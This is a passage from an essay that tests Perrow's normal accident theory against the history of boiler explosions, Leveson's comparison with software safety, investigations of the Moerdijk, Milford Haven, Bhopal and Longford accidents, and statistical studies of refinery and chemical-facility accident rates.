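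The investigators also exploded boilers in an abandoned quarry outside Philadelphia. They raised the pressure in one gradually, and it burst as violently as if the pressure had risen suddenly. A crew that watched only for sudden changes could therefore miss the danger.

French law required steamboat boilers to have safety plugs made from an alloy that melted at a set temperature. A melting plug would either sound an alarm or open a hole to let steam out. The Institute found that steam pressure could squeeze some of the metals out of the alloy, so what remained might not melt when it should. One of the investigators, Alexander Dallas Bache, solved this by enclosing the alloy in a metal tube, which conducted heat to the alloy but shielded it from the pressure.

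This supports Perrow's point that safeguards can fail in unplanned ways, since the designers had considered how heat would affect the plug but overlooked the pressure. But it also shows that such a fault can be manageable when people test the device under realistic conditions. Later plugs were still unreliable. In March 1866, the water in a Manchester boiler fell eight or nine inches too low, and the plugs in both furnaces failed to prevent the accident.

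Crews usually checked the water level by opening small taps, called gauge cocks, at different heights to see whether water or steam came out. The historian J. G. Burke, quoted in a sailors' forum thread also called *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, reports that the Institute found these taps did not show the true level. A glass tube was much more accurate if it was free of sediment. In an 1840 report for the Senate's Committee on Commerce, Senator Ruggles explained that foaming water could make the taps wrong by as much as six inches.

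The Institute published its findings in 1836 and 1837, but the old theories lasted a long time. Ruggles still blamed most western explosions on water meeting overheated metal and steam. In 1866 a Leicester jury accepted the exploding-gas theory for one boiler, though Marten said it had burst because its manhole weakened the shell. Marten thought such theories did harm because they led boiler attendants to think the causes were beyond them.

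### Marten's table

Marten was chief engineer of a company that inspected and insured boilers in the English Midlands. In 1866 he presented a list of every explosion he could trace since 1800. It contained 1,046 explosions, which killed 4,076 people and injured 2,903. He could not assign a cause to 397 of them, so the shares below are of the other 649.

| Cause | Explosions | Share of the 649 |
|---|---|---|
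| Worn, corroded or deteriorated plates and rivets | 145 | 22% |
| Excess pressure, from wedged or overweighted safety valves or other carelessness | 137 | 21% |
| Faulty construction, missing supports or neglected repairs | 125 | 19% |
| Collapse of internal tubes, generally because they were too weak | 119 | 18% |
| Low water, deposits on the plates, or flames reaching plates above the water line | 114 | 18% |
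| Outside causes, such as lightning or a fire in the building | 9 | 1% |

Marten admitted that many of these causes were "no doubt incorrect". He concluded that frequent inspection was the best protection, and he had a commercial interest in that conclusion. But his evidence is good, because an inspector could have found most of the faults in the table before the boilers burst.

### Do boilers fit Perrow's theory?

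The table suggests that boilers are tightly coupled but fairly linear, which would put them near the dam on Perrow's chart. In nearly every classified case, the metal was too thin, the design was too weak, the pressure was too high or the water was too low. These are component failure accidents, and the main thing people lacked was knowledge. Some might count as Downer's "epistemic accidents", because builders were slow to accept that wide internal tubes needed strengthening rings.

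In his reports on individual explosions, Marten also repeatedly concluded that the boiler could not bear its ordinary working pressure. For example, a boiler that exploded at Walsall in January 1866 normally ran at 18 pounds, and a recording gauge showed that the pressure had not exceeded 20.

The 397 unexplained explosions are a difficulty, because they make up 38 per cent of the list and complicated accidents are probably harder to explain. But Marten's later figures suggest that most of them were unexplained only because nobody had recorded enough. Between June 1866 and June 1870, he failed to classify only six of the 219 explosions he listed in the United Kingdom, but 325 of the 346 he listed abroad. A difference between British and foreign boilers is unlikely to account for so large a gap.

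Better investigation may also have changed who got the blame. Marten attributed 28 per cent of the classified British explosions before June 1866 to excess pressure and 19 per cent to worn or corroded plates. For the next four years, the figures were 12 per cent and 42 per cent. Marten complained that people often condemned attendants "almost unheard", so some of the earlier verdicts were probably wrong, though boilers may also have been getting older and their attendants more careful.

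A more serious problem is that the table allows only one cause per explosion. If Marten had classified Three Mile Island this way, he would probably have put it under low water and left out the closed valves, the false indicator light and the misleading gauge. A table like his therefore can't show that system accidents were rare, because it would look much the same if they were common.

The longer descriptions do contain the kind of hidden interaction that Perrow had in mind:

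- Some builders put the safety valve on the steam pipe, beyond the valve that shut off steam to the engine. Stopping the engine then cut the boiler off from its safety valve just as steam began to build up.
- Owners covered boilers with ashes to save heat. Rain and leaking steam soaked the ashes, which corroded the plates underneath and hid the damage. One set of boilers became dangerously thin in less than two years.
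- Western steamboats had several boilers side by side, joined by pipes. When passengers crowded to one side at a landing, the boat tilted and water ran out of the higher boilers into the lower ones, leaving hot metal bare.

The steamboat case fits Perrow's theory most closely, since few people would expect a crowd on deck to affect the water level in a boiler. Ruggles thought a safety law made this problem worse. The law required crews to open the safety valve at stops, which he warned would use up the remaining water faster unless they also kept the pump running. His account of what happened next relied on the theory that the Institute's experiment had contradicted, but his worry about losing water was sound.

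Attendants could also be misled by their instruments. A boiler at Halifax burst in May 1866 because the water was low. Marten thought the attendant might have misread the level because the glass gauge was set unusually low. The misleading water level reading at Three Mile Island was similar, but at Halifax a single badly placed gauge would be enough to explain the mistake.

Tampering is weaker evidence for Perrow's theory. In one of Marten's cases, somebody fastened three bricks to the lever of a safety valve and lit the fires early, hoping to have plenty of steam by morning. That disabled the main safeguard in a foreseeable way. Leveson points out that designers wrongly assumed people would use safety devices conscientiously, when owners and operators could get more work out of an engine by overriding them. Hopkins's explanation, bad management, fits these cases better than complexity does.

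The worst boiler disaster, the explosion of the steamboat *Sultana* near Memphis on 27 April 1865, combined several of these problems. Estimates of the death toll range from 1,500 to more than 1,800. According to *Steam boiler safety and the deadliest maritime disaster in U.S. history* (Budimir, 2025), the boat was carrying more than six times its permitted number of passengers, which made it sway and shifted the water in its boilers, already too low.

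The boat had four interconnected boilers, and one had been bulging and leaking. *The Greatest Maritime Disaster in U.S. History*, published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, reports that the captain was short of money. Instead of waiting three or four days for a new boiler, he accepted a hasty repair with a patch thinner than the original wall.

The *Sultana* had the latest safety equipment, including a device that opened at 150 pounds per square inch. But such a device can't protect a boiler that has become too weak to hold that pressure. The explosion probably wasn't a system accident by Perrow's standard, because overloading the boat and patching the boiler badly were large, avoidable mistakes. The boat's swaying and its linked boilers do make it look partly like one.

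### How people regained control

In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati. The death toll is uncertain. Ruggles gives 120, while *Invention & Technology* reports more than 300 passengers and only 117 survivors. Congress had ignored the Franklin Institute's proposals for inspection and minimum standards, but then passed a law requiring inspections.

Ruggles found that some inspectors had issued certificates without boarding the boat, and that the law did not punish them for it. He proposed testing each boiler with water at three times its permitted pressure, and fitting a second safety valve that the engineer could open but not hold shut. He also wanted gauges where passengers could see them.

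Congress passed a much stronger act in 1852, which created a federal inspection service for steamboats. Leveson credits it with reducing steamboat accidents, but this is hard to confirm from the raw counts. The Patent Commissioner's figures average about seven explosions a year before 1849. In 1880 there were 15 on American vessels, according to Hartford insurance company figures in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. The later count also includes tugs, yachts and dredges, and neither source gives the number of boilers in use. The act did not prevent the *Sultana* disaster.

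The 1852 act did not cover boilers in factories or locomotives, and insurers partly filled the gap. They had good reason to inspect the boilers they covered, because they had to pay for explosions. The Hartford company, founded the year after the *Sultana* disaster, became a leader in American boiler safety. In Britain, companies like Marten's did similar work. Marten opposed compulsory government inspection because he thought it would make owners stop feeling responsible for their boilers.

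In 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state enacted a set of boiler rules in 1908, and in 1914 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published the first edition of its Boiler Code, a common set of engineering rules. Industry had resisted such rules as government interference in private business.

The table below brings together counts from Leveson, Marten and Scientific American.

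| Boilers counted | Period | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US steamboats | 1816–1848 | 233 | 2,562 | 78 |
| All UK boilers | June 1866–June 1870 | 219 | 315 | 79 |
| All US boilers | 1880 | 170 | 259 | 259 |
| All British boilers | 1905 | no figure | 14 | 14 |
| All US boilers | 1905 | no figure | 383 | 383 |

British deaths from boiler explosions fell by more than four-fifths between the late 1860s and 1905, while American deaths rose. Leveson attributes the British improvement to strict standards that Britain enforced in the late nineteenth century and the United States mostly did not. The United States had about twice as many people as Britain in 1905 but 27 times as many deaths, so population alone cannot explain the difference.

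Standards may not explain all of the improvement either. Builders had stopped making some of the weakest designs by 1870, and these totals don't separate the effects of inspection, better materials and better designs. The figures also stop before the 1914 code could have had any effect. Budimir's claim that such rules made boilers much safer is plausible, but he gives no counts to support it.

With these measures, inspectors and engineers made the first tear in a boiler less likely, which worked because a few well-understood faults caused most tears. The system remained tightly coupled, since water at 180°C still flashes to steam if a modern boiler tears open. Perrow did not claim that accidents in linear systems are inevitable, so this result is consistent with his theory.

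Faults known in the nineteenth century still recur when inspection lapses. At the Salem Harbor power station in Massachusetts, ash collected in a closed space beside the boiler tubes and mixed with water from cleaning. According to Power Magazine, the official report of 2008 found that the wet ash had corroded the tubes until they failed. Maintenance World's *Anatomy of a Boiler Failure* reports that nobody had opened the space for at least ten years and that about 2,500 maintenance jobs were waiting. Marten had described similar damage from wet ashes in 1866. CSB's *Pressure Vessel Explosion at Loy-Lange Box Company* (2022), a federal investigation of a 2017 explosion in St. Louis, also lists corrosion, inspection and repair among its key issues.

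Modern boilers have more automatic protection, but it can also fail. *Two Boilers and a Water Heater* (White, 2018) describes a near miss at a hospital in Utah. The pump that supplied the boiler with water failed, and so did both devices meant to shut the boiler down when the water was low. The boiler kept heating without water until people saw smoke coming from the boiler room.

### Leveson's comparison with software

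Leveson wrote about boilers in 1992 because engineers were starting to let computers control dangerous machines. She thought that computer hardware had improved faster than people's ability to write reliable software, much as steam engines had improved faster than boilers. In both cases, engineers added safeguards before they understood the failures.

Leveson's main example of such a safeguard is N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs for the same task and the system uses the majority answer. Engineers borrowed the idea from hardware, where spare parts protect against random breakdowns. But software fails because of design mistakes, and several teams may make the same one. She cites a series of experiments that cast doubt on the assumption that the programs would fail independently, which is the common-mode problem again. Like the makers of the French plugs, engineers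 relied on a safeguard without testing the assumption behind it.

She also describes the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. Its designers removed the usual physical interlocks because they trusted software to do the same job. After several massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal, the company put physical safety devices back.

She recommends keeping critical software simple and making it more complicated only as engineers learn. The computerised shutdown system at a Canadian nuclear plant had about 6,000 lines of code, few enough for engineers to check with formal methods as well as ordinary tests. The system then proposed for Sizewell B in England had 100,000 lines and combined shutdown with routine control, although the usual rule is to keep the two independent.

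The comparison between boilers and software is a good argument for experiments and against blaming operators, but it gives less reason to expect that software can become safe as quickly as boilers did. An inspector can pump a boiler up to three times its working pressure, and if the shell holds, it will very probably hold at normal pressure that day. Software has no equivalent test, because a program that has handled a million inputs correctly can still fail on the next one.

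## Chemical plants: what accident investigations found

Marten's table gave each boiler explosion a single cause, so it could not show whether several failures had combined. Investigators of modern chemical accidents may write hundreds of pages about one explosion, often with a computer log of the alarms and pressures beforehand. If system accidents are as typical of these plants as Perrow thought, these reports are a good place to look for them.

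### What makes a chemical plant complex

Engineers save fuel by using the heat from one stage of a process to warm another. This links stages that may otherwise have little to do with each other. If a later stage that heats an earlier one cools down, the earlier stage gets less heat and sends less product on to the later stage, which may then cool further. An operator who sees trouble in one stage may therefore be looking at the effect of a fault in the other.

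Stages also share steam, cooling water, electricity and nitrogen, an unreactive gas used to keep oxygen out. They usually share a flare, which burns off surplus gas. A fault in any of these can cause a common-mode failure.

The reactions take place in closed steel vessels, so operators infer what is happening from temperatures, pressures and liquid levels at a few points, much as the staff at Three Mile Island inferred the water level in the core. If two substances react in a way nobody intended, the plant may have no instrument in the right place to detect it.

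Chemical plants are tightly coupled because operators can't pause a half-finished reaction, and because some reactions release heat that speeds them up. As a rule of thumb, many reactions go about twice as fast for every 10°C rise in temperature. A patch 50°C hotter than its surroundings then reacts about 32 times as fast, but it loses heat only in proportion to the temperature difference. Beyond a certain point, the reaction produces heat faster than it can escape. Engineers call this a runaway, and it continues until the ingredients run out, somebody cools the mixture or the vessel bursts.

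### The restart at Moerdijk

On 3 June 2014, a runaway chemical reaction destroyed part of a Shell plant that made ingredients for plastics at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. The fullest account is the Dutch Safety Board's official report, *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015).

The explosion happened in Unit 4800, which had two reactors. Liquid and gas from each reactor flowed into a separator. Gas from separator 1 went to reactor 2, and gas from separator 2 went to the flare. A single pump moved liquid through the whole unit.

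Shell had stopped the plant in late May to replace the catalyst, which came as small pellets containing copper, chromium and barium. Restarting the unit took five steps:

1. Remove the oxygen and check for leaks.
2. Flush the unit with ethylbenzene, a flammable liquid.
3. Fill it with clean ethylbenzene and circulate this over the pellets.
4. Heat the unit.
5. Treat the catalyst with hydrogen to make it ready for production.

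The unit exploded during step 4. In this type of reactor, liquid trickles over the pellets instead of covering them, so a plate at the top has to spread it evenly. The plate needs a steady flow of liquid and enough nitrogen. That evening the nitrogen flow was about 240 kilograms an hour, although the designers had calculated that it should be 475. The flow of ethylbenzene to reactor 2 also became unsteady and fell almost to zero twice in the last hour, and some of the pellets stayed dry.

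At about 90°C, the ethylbenzene began to react with the oxygen in barium chromate, one of the catalyst's ingredients. Where the catalyst pellets were wet, the liquid carried the heat away. The dry patches kept getting hotter, and at about 180°C the ethylbenzene also began to react with copper oxide in the pellets, producing gas.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:15 | The control panel operator starts circulating ethylbenzene |
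| 20:56 | After about 45 minutes of steady flow, the operator starts heating the unit |
| 21:00 | The flow to reactor 2 becomes unsteady |
| 21:28 | The operator adds more heat because the unit is warming too slowly |
| 22:16 | Liquid rises too high in separator 2, and a safety device closes the gas line to the flare |
| 22:45 | The pressure has crept up to 7.8 bar |
| 22:47 | The pressure starts to climb steeply |
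| 22:48:03 | The first high-pressure alarm sounds, at 12 bar |
| 22:48:26 | Reactor 2 explodes, and separator 1 follows about 20 seconds later |

The flare line's closure is the kind of interaction Perrow had in mind. The safety device kept flammable liquid out of the flare, as intended, but it also trapped the gas that the hidden reaction was producing. It had already closed the line once that evening, and the operator had reopened it. The second time, the liquid soon fell back to a safe level, but the line stayed closed for the remaining 32 minutes. The Dutch Safety Board could not explain why the device was not reset.

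In *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, Leveson applied her control model to the case and concluded that no physical safeguard failed until the vessels burst. The relief valves were too small for such a rapid rise in pressure, but nobody had designed them for one. She relied on the official report and did not conduct a separate investigation. The accident can still fit Perrow's definition, because he counts faulty designs and procedures as failures, as well as broken parts.

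Debris landed up to 800 metres away. Two contractors working nearby suffered bruises and burns. A prosecutor called it "pure luck" that the explosion did not become a major disaster (DutchNews.nl, 2019).

### What the operators could see

The operators had 23 seconds between the first pressure alarm and the explosion. They could have reopened the flare line at any time in the half hour before that, or stopped heating at any time in the previous two hours, but they did not know that they needed to intervene. As with the corroding boilers at Aberaman, the coupling was extremely tight only at the end.

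There were some warning signs. The difference in pressure between the top and bottom of a catalyst bed is normally 20 to 50 millibar, but in reactor 2 it swung between 100 and 200 millibar for an hour and a half. Alarms for high liquid levels also went off repeatedly. But levels had been unsteady in earlier restarts too, so the operators thought this was normal. The reactors had too few temperature sensors to detect the dangerous hot patches.

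The panel operator and the team leader were experienced in normal production, but neither had restarted this unit after a change of catalyst, a job that came up only every three or four years. The control system was also set up for normal production, so they had to do most of the restart by hand.

The controls also affected one another. Leveson notes that adjusting the temperature of a liquid flow also changed its volume, and that the level in separator 1 was linked to the flow into reactor 2. The pump was too powerful for the size of the separators, so the operators had to keep the valves almost closed, which made the flows harder to steady.

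The written instructions did not include the heating rate of 30°C an hour that the designers had specified, so the operator, the team leader and a process engineer agreed on 50°C an hour. Reactor 1 went from 20°C to 130°C in two hours, an average of 55°C an hour.

Shell trained its operators to stabilise, slow or stop a process that went outside its limits. They could make an exception during a restart, but only if they fully understood the cause. The Dutch Safety Board concluded that they did not and that they should have intervened. Leveson finds their decisions understandable and asks, "If the designers did not believe such a scenario existed, why would the operators?" She seems to be right, because a requirement to understand the cause does little to restrain operators who wrongly think they do, and these operators got their mistaken belief from Shell.

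### Could Shell have foreseen the reaction?

The belief that ethylbenzene did not react with the catalyst dated from 1977, when Shell heated the two together to 130°C in a laboratory and found no reaction. The test was sensible, but almost everything about the process changed afterwards.

In the 1977 test reactor, liquid covered the pellets completely, so there were no dry patches. Shell later switched to the trickling design, and then to another manufacturer's catalyst. In 2011 that manufacturer changed its production method, and the catalyst's share of chromium(VI) compounds, strong sources of oxygen, rose from 0.1–0.2 per cent to as much as 5 per cent. The new figure was on the catalyst's safety sheet, but the manufacturer didn't point it out because it was within the agreed specification. When Shell's staff assessed the new version in 2014, they assumed it had the same properties as the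 old one and did no laboratory test.

The Dutch Safety Board concluded that a basic test would have revealed the reaction. KIVI's *boom what happened* reports that one of Shell's senior safety engineers told a meeting of Dutch engineers that Shell had left this reaction out of its test programme because it thought the liquid was inert. In 2019 a court ruled that Shell had not done enough to prevent the accident and fined the company €2.5 million for the explosion and a later gas leak, according to NL Times' *Shell fined €2.5 million for Moerdijk explosion* (2019).

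So Shell could have foreseen the reaction, although it did not. Perrow's argument from numbers does not show otherwise, because Unit 4800 handled only about six substances, counting the catalyst, and six substances make just 15 pairs. Shell could have retested every pair whenever one of the substances changed, and its own rules required it to assess the risks of such changes.

The complete sequence, including the dry patches and the closed flare line, would have been much harder to predict. Following the design would not have prevented the dry patches. Shell calculated after the accident that the plate needed about 1,700 kilograms of nitrogen an hour, more than three times the designers' figure. But Shell did not need to predict the whole sequence to prevent the accident. If it had known about the reaction, it could have chosen another liquid or treated the catalyst without liquid, which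 the manufacturer recommended as its general method.

Moerdijk also looks like one of Downer's epistemic accidents, because everyone from the designers to the operators shared a false belief. According to Leveson, Shell's engineers and managers could not imagine an explosion of this kind. The belief was reasonable in 1977 but hard to defend by 2014, partly because of two earlier runaway reactions.

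One occurred at Moerdijk in 1999, when staff added too much hydrogen too quickly and a reactor reached about 200°C. Shell fitted more temperature protection but still considered a runaway impossible in these reactors. The other occurred during heating at a sister plant in Nanhai, China, in April 2010. The temperature passed 685°C; the reactors at Moerdijk were designed for 210°C. Nanhai's operators suspected the ethylbenzene, but Shell's investigators blamed a hydrogen leak and did not look into that possibility.

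The catalyst at Nanhai predated the manufacturer's change and presumably contained much less chromium(VI), so the cause there may have been different and the incident is a weaker warning than it first appears. Even so, a temperature more than 400°C above the design limit was a good reason to repeat a cheap laboratory test.

### Alarms at Milford Haven

The operators at Moerdijk misread alarms because they expected them, while those at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, had too many alarms on 24 July 1994. Lightning had started a fire that morning and disturbed several units. A valve that should have let liquid out of one vessel was stuck shut, although the control system showed it as open. At Three Mile Island, the relief valve was stuck open while its indicator suggested it was closed. At Milford Haven, the liquid backed up and overfilled a drum in the flare system. The liquid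 then broke a corroded pipe, and about 20 tonnes of flammable material escaped and exploded. Twenty-six people were injured, none fatally.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if they had split the alarms evenly, each would have had less than five seconds to read an alarm, work out what it meant and act on it.

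Alarms illustrate Perrow's premise that safeguards are themselves parts of the system. Each alarm may be useful when a single thing goes wrong, but in a plant with many connections, one fault disturbs dozens of measurements at once. Operators then get the most alarms when they have the least time to read them. Adding another alarm after each accident can make this worse.

But the overload is easy to foresee, because engineers can count how many alarms a disturbance sets off. The refinery could also have found the other main faults at Milford Haven. The investigators criticised a change to the flare system that nobody had properly assessed, and displays that gave no overview of the process. Nobody foresaw the combination of faults, although it was foreseeable. The refinery was also not tightly coupled all morning. The explosion came about five hours after the first disturbance, and staff had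 kept the unit running when they should have shut it down.

The problem persisted into the 2020s. Before a fire killed two employees at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, in September 2022, operators received more than 3,700 alarms in 12 hours, or about one every 12 seconds, according to Chemistry World's report on the official investigation. BP had investigated a related incident in the same part of the refinery in 2019 but had added no new safeguards to prevent another.

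Operators under pressure may also switch off safeguards. According to *safety board report ovv on esso 2017 fire*, a team at an ExxonMobil refinery was trying to restart a furnace, but a device that protected it against low flow prevented the restart. The team bypassed the device at 8.29 p.m., and the furnace was running a minute later. Less than an hour after that, a fire was detected.

### Bhopal and the role of luck

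The worst chemical accident in history happened in December 1984, when a pesticide plant at Bhopal in India, run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, released toxic gas over the city at night. In *Accidents, Normal* Perrow puts the deaths at between 4,000 and 10,000. Bhopal was not a system accident in Perrow's sense.

Perrow did not count Bhopal as a normal accident because the mistakes behind it were large and avoidable, and the details support him. The release began when water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid that reacts with water and gives off heat. The refrigeration that should have kept the tank cold had been switched off, and the flare that might have burned some of the gas was disconnected for repairs. The accident was foreseeable without a theory of hidden interactions, because the reaction with water was well known and anyone who checked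 could see the state of the safety equipment.

Bhopal also suggests that slack does not always make a system safer. The gas that killed people there came from a tank between two stages of a process. Such a tank loosens the coupling, because one stage can keep working while the other is stopped.

Perrow concluded instead that catastrophes are difficult to produce. Hundreds of plants with the potential for a disaster on this scale had operated for decades, but there had been only one Bhopal. Such a disaster requires a large amount of toxic or explosive material, wind in the wrong direction or a spark, and many people nearby who get no warning. He gives several cases in which one of these conditions was missing. A cloud of explosive vapour drifted over a Florida suburb at night, when there was no traffic to ignite it. The explosion that destroyed the Flixborough works in England in 1974 happened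 on a Saturday, when few people were at work.

After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None was as deadly, because the other conditions for a catastrophe were absent. If each release had a one in six chance of becoming a catastrophe, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 17. The true chance per release may be far lower, but 17 releases are too few to establish that.

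Perrow's point also implies that a good safety record can mislead a company. The number of deaths depends on the wind and the time of day as well as on how well staff control the plant, so a company could lose control many times before anybody died, and conclude from the absence of deaths that it was safe.

### Longford: the parent company knew

In September 1998 an explosion at Esso's gas plant at Longford, Australia, killed two workers and cut off most of the gas supply to the state of Victoria for about two weeks. Hopkins gave expert evidence to the official inquiry and wrote a book on the accident, *Lessons from Longford*. *Safety and accident analysis* summarises the book and quotes it at length.

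The plant had lost its flow of warm oil, so a heat exchanger became extremely cold. Steel can become brittle at very low temperatures, and when technicians restored the flow, the sudden warmth cracked the exchanger. Fuel escaped and caught fire.

Hopkins blames Esso's managers for the Longford accident, although the company blamed its operators. In 1992 Esso had moved its Longford engineers to Melbourne to save money, and it expected operators to telephone them for help. When the trouble began, nobody on site understood the danger of putting warm oil into cold metal. Exxon, the parent company, knew about this danger from earlier incidents, but Esso's procedures at Longford did not cover it.

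Esso had also never carried out a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP) of plant 1, the part of the site where the accident began. In such a study, a team goes through a plant systematically, imagining what might go wrong at each point and how to prevent it. Staff at Longford therefore did not foresee the cracking, although they could have, since others in the company already knew about it.

The fire is better evidence for Perrow's theory. Pipes connected plant 1 to plants 2 and 3, and fuel kept flowing through them into the fire. Staff did not fully understand the connections and took a long time to find and close them all. This is interactive complexity, but it prolonged the accident rather than causing it. A HAZOP might have found these links too.

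Like Leveson, Hopkins thinks a company can plan for the dangerous state, in this case the loss of warm oil, without predicting every sequence of events that leads to it. He accepts that plants become complicated as people add to them over the years, but thinks the solution is to check for new hazards after every physical change.

The Moerdijk accident shows that this solution only works if people notice what has changed. Shell had a procedure for checking changes, and its staff assessed the new catalyst, but they assumed it was the same as the old one and so saw nothing to test. Hopkins can fairly reply that they would have noticed the difference if somebody had read the safety sheet.

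### Hindsight and the missing comparisons

All four accidents now look foreseeable, but this may partly reflect *hindsight bias*, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once we know it happened. An investigator at Moerdijk knew that ethylbenzene and the catalyst were the two substances to test and that one line on one safety sheet mattered, whereas Shell's staff had thousands of pages of such information. Leveson treats phrases like "should have" in accident reports as a sign of this bias, and advises investigators to ask why an action made sense to the person at the time.

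Official inspectors can also judge a plant differently after an accident. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow describes another Union Carbide plant, in West Virginia, which government inspectors declared very safe shortly before it released toxic gas that sent about 100 people to hospital. The inspectors then returned and called the plant an accident waiting to happen.

Similarly, Shell's internal review in 2013 gave the Moerdijk site good marks for managing changes, assessing risks and learning from incidents. Regulators had recorded only one breach of the major-accident rules there in five years. After the explosion, the Dutch Safety Board found serious weaknesses in all three areas. The early reviewers were probably somewhat careless, and the later investigators were probably somewhat harsher because they knew about the explosion.

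A simple calculation shows why Perrow's complaint about unvisited plants matters. Suppose there are 20 common management faults and that each is present in 30 per cent of all plants, whether or not they have accidents. An investigator who visits any plant will find six of them on average, and the chance of finding at least one is more than 99.9 per cent. If that plant has just exploded, the faults will look like causes even if none of them had any effect. (The numbers are invented, but long lists of faults are normal in accident reports.)

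Unusually, the Moerdijk explosion can be roughly compared with an incident at another plant. At Nanhai, the same kind of unit had a runaway at the same stage and the flare line also closed, but there was no explosion. Staff at Nanhai reopened the line in time and could feed nitrogen into both reactors. They had also circulated the liquid for six hours before heating it, compared with 45 minutes at Moerdijk. Their central pump had also broken down, which happened to help by stopping the supply of ethylbenzene to the reaction. The comparison supports the view that the closed flare line mattered at Moerdijk, but with four differences and only two plants, nobody can tell how much each difference contributed.

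These objections apply more to some findings than to others. Chemists can measure in a laboratory the temperature at which ethylbenzene and the catalyst react, and hindsight does not alter the result. The claim that Esso's cost-cutting caused the explosion at Longford is much harder to test, because other companies also moved their engineers to head offices and nobody counted how many of those companies had accidents. Hopkins's explanation is plausible and well supported by the details of the case, but an investigation of a single plant can't show how much such decisions raise the risk.

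## Statistical tests and a laboratory experiment

Statistics from many plants can show whether plants with a certain feature have more accidents than others. Researchers have rarely used such statistics to test Perrow's theory. *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) notes that there had been very few tests of any kind since his book came out in 1984.

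### Wolf's index of refinery complexity

Oil refineries suit such a test because their hazards are similar but some run many more processes than others. Frederick Wolf of Pacific Lutheran University first studied 36 refineries in a doctoral dissertation in 2000.

Wolf described a refinery as a set of units, links and nodes. A unit is one process, such as distillation. The links are the pipes that carry material between units. The nodes are the points where pipes and units meet, and where staff monitor and control quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature.

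His index is the largest number of different states the whole refinery could be in:

*C* = the product of all the *q*(*i*, *j*, *k*)

Here *q*(*i*, *j*, *k*) is the number of possible states of quantity *k* at node *j* of unit *i*. Suppose each unit has two nodes, staff monitor three quantities at each node, and each quantity can be low, normal or high. One unit then has 3⁶ = 729 possible states, and a refinery with ten such units has 729¹⁰, or about 4 × 10²⁸.

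Wolf judged coupling by the type of process. He classed continuous processes as tightly coupled because their steps have a fixed order and timing, with little slack between them. He considered batch processes more loosely coupled.

The results agreed with Perrow. *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005) summarises the finding that refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous materials and more fires and explosions.

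Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, studied 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997. The outcome was the number of accidental releases large enough that the refinery had to report them to the authorities. The main finding was that the number of releases was related to a refinery's financial resources (p = .01). If resources made no difference, a relationship at least that strong would turn up in about 1 in 100 samples.

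Wolf suggests that tight coupling may come partly from managers' decisions under budget pressure, as well as from the process itself. This is plausible because slack, such as spare staff and equipment, costs money. But it makes Perrow's explanation harder to separate from Hopkins's. If a budget cut tightens the coupling, an accident that follows is evidence for both explanations.

*Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety* also covers 70 US refineries over those years. It controls for complexity and coupling and reports the same link between resources and releases. Resources were also related to workers' rate of injury and illness. Surprisingly, capital spending on health, safety and the environment was not significantly related to either outcome.

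That is only weak evidence that added safety equipment achieves little, though Perrow might read it that way. Refineries with bad records may respond by spending more on safety, which would hide any benefit.

### More parts, more single failures

The main weakness of Wolf's complexity result is that a plant with more parts also has more parts that can fail on their own. Suppose each control point has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a release by itself. A refinery with 100 control points would then average one release every ten years, and one with 1,000 would average one every year. The larger refinery would have ten times as many releases even though no failures interacted.

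Wolf's index can't rule this out. If every quantity has three possible states, the index is 3 raised to the number of quantities, so it ranks refineries in the same order as the number of quantities they monitor. The formula also has no term for which units affect each other, so ten interconnected units would get the same score as ten separate units with the same nodes.

The outcome measure has a similar problem, because it counts any release that is big enough, whether it came from one corroded pipe or from four failures that interacted in a way nobody expected. Larger refineries also handle more material, so the same kind of leak is more likely to exceed the reporting threshold there.

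A sharper test would compare the number of releases with the number of parts in each plant. A plant with ten times as many parts has ten times as many chances of a single failure but about a hundred times as many pairs of parts, so if interactions cause most releases, the number of releases should rise faster than the number of parts. Researchers could also read the investigation of each release and count only those with several interacting causes, although they would then have to decide what people could have foreseen.

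### Accident histories from 15,000 facilities

A much larger set of records comes from a law the US Congress passed in 1990, after Bhopal and an explosion in Pasadena, Texas, that killed 23 people. Under the law, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires facilities that hold more than a set amount of any listed chemical to file a risk management plan. The list has 77 toxic and 63 flammable substances, according to *The Role of Hazardousness and Regulatory Practice in the Accidental Release*. Each plan includes the facility's accidents over the previous five years.

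Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues (2007) analysed these records in *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule*. The first round of filings, in 1999 and 2000, covered 15,145 facilities, which reported 1,896 accidents. The accidents killed 32 workers and injured 1,923.

Most facilities had no accidents, while 1,173 had at least one and 338 had more than one. If the accidents had been spread among facilities at random, about 1,780 would have had at least one and about 110 more than one. Some facilities were therefore much more accident-prone than others, or at least much more willing to report accidents.

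Facility size explains part of the difference. The chance of an accident in five years was under 3 per cent for facilities with fewer than ten full-time employees and nearly 30 per cent for those with 1,000.

The amount of dangerous material also mattered. For each chemical, the researchers counted how many times the legal threshold would have to double to reach the largest quantity on site, then added up the counts for each facility. A facility with one chemical at 32 times its threshold scores 5, because five doublings make 32. The chance of an accident was under 4 per cent for facilities that scored less than 5, about 40 per cent for scores of 50 to 150, and close to 100 per cent for scores of 300 to 400.

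This score is a poor measure of interactive complexity. Five chemicals, each at twice its threshold, also score 5, but they make ten pairs that might react with each other, while a single chemical makes none. Perrow would expect the facility with five chemicals to have more system accidents, even though the two facilities have the same score.

Toxic chemicals were associated more with injuries to workers, and flammable ones more with damage to property. Accidents were more common in the Mid-Atlantic, Southeast and South Central states, mostly because facilities there were larger and held more hazardous material.

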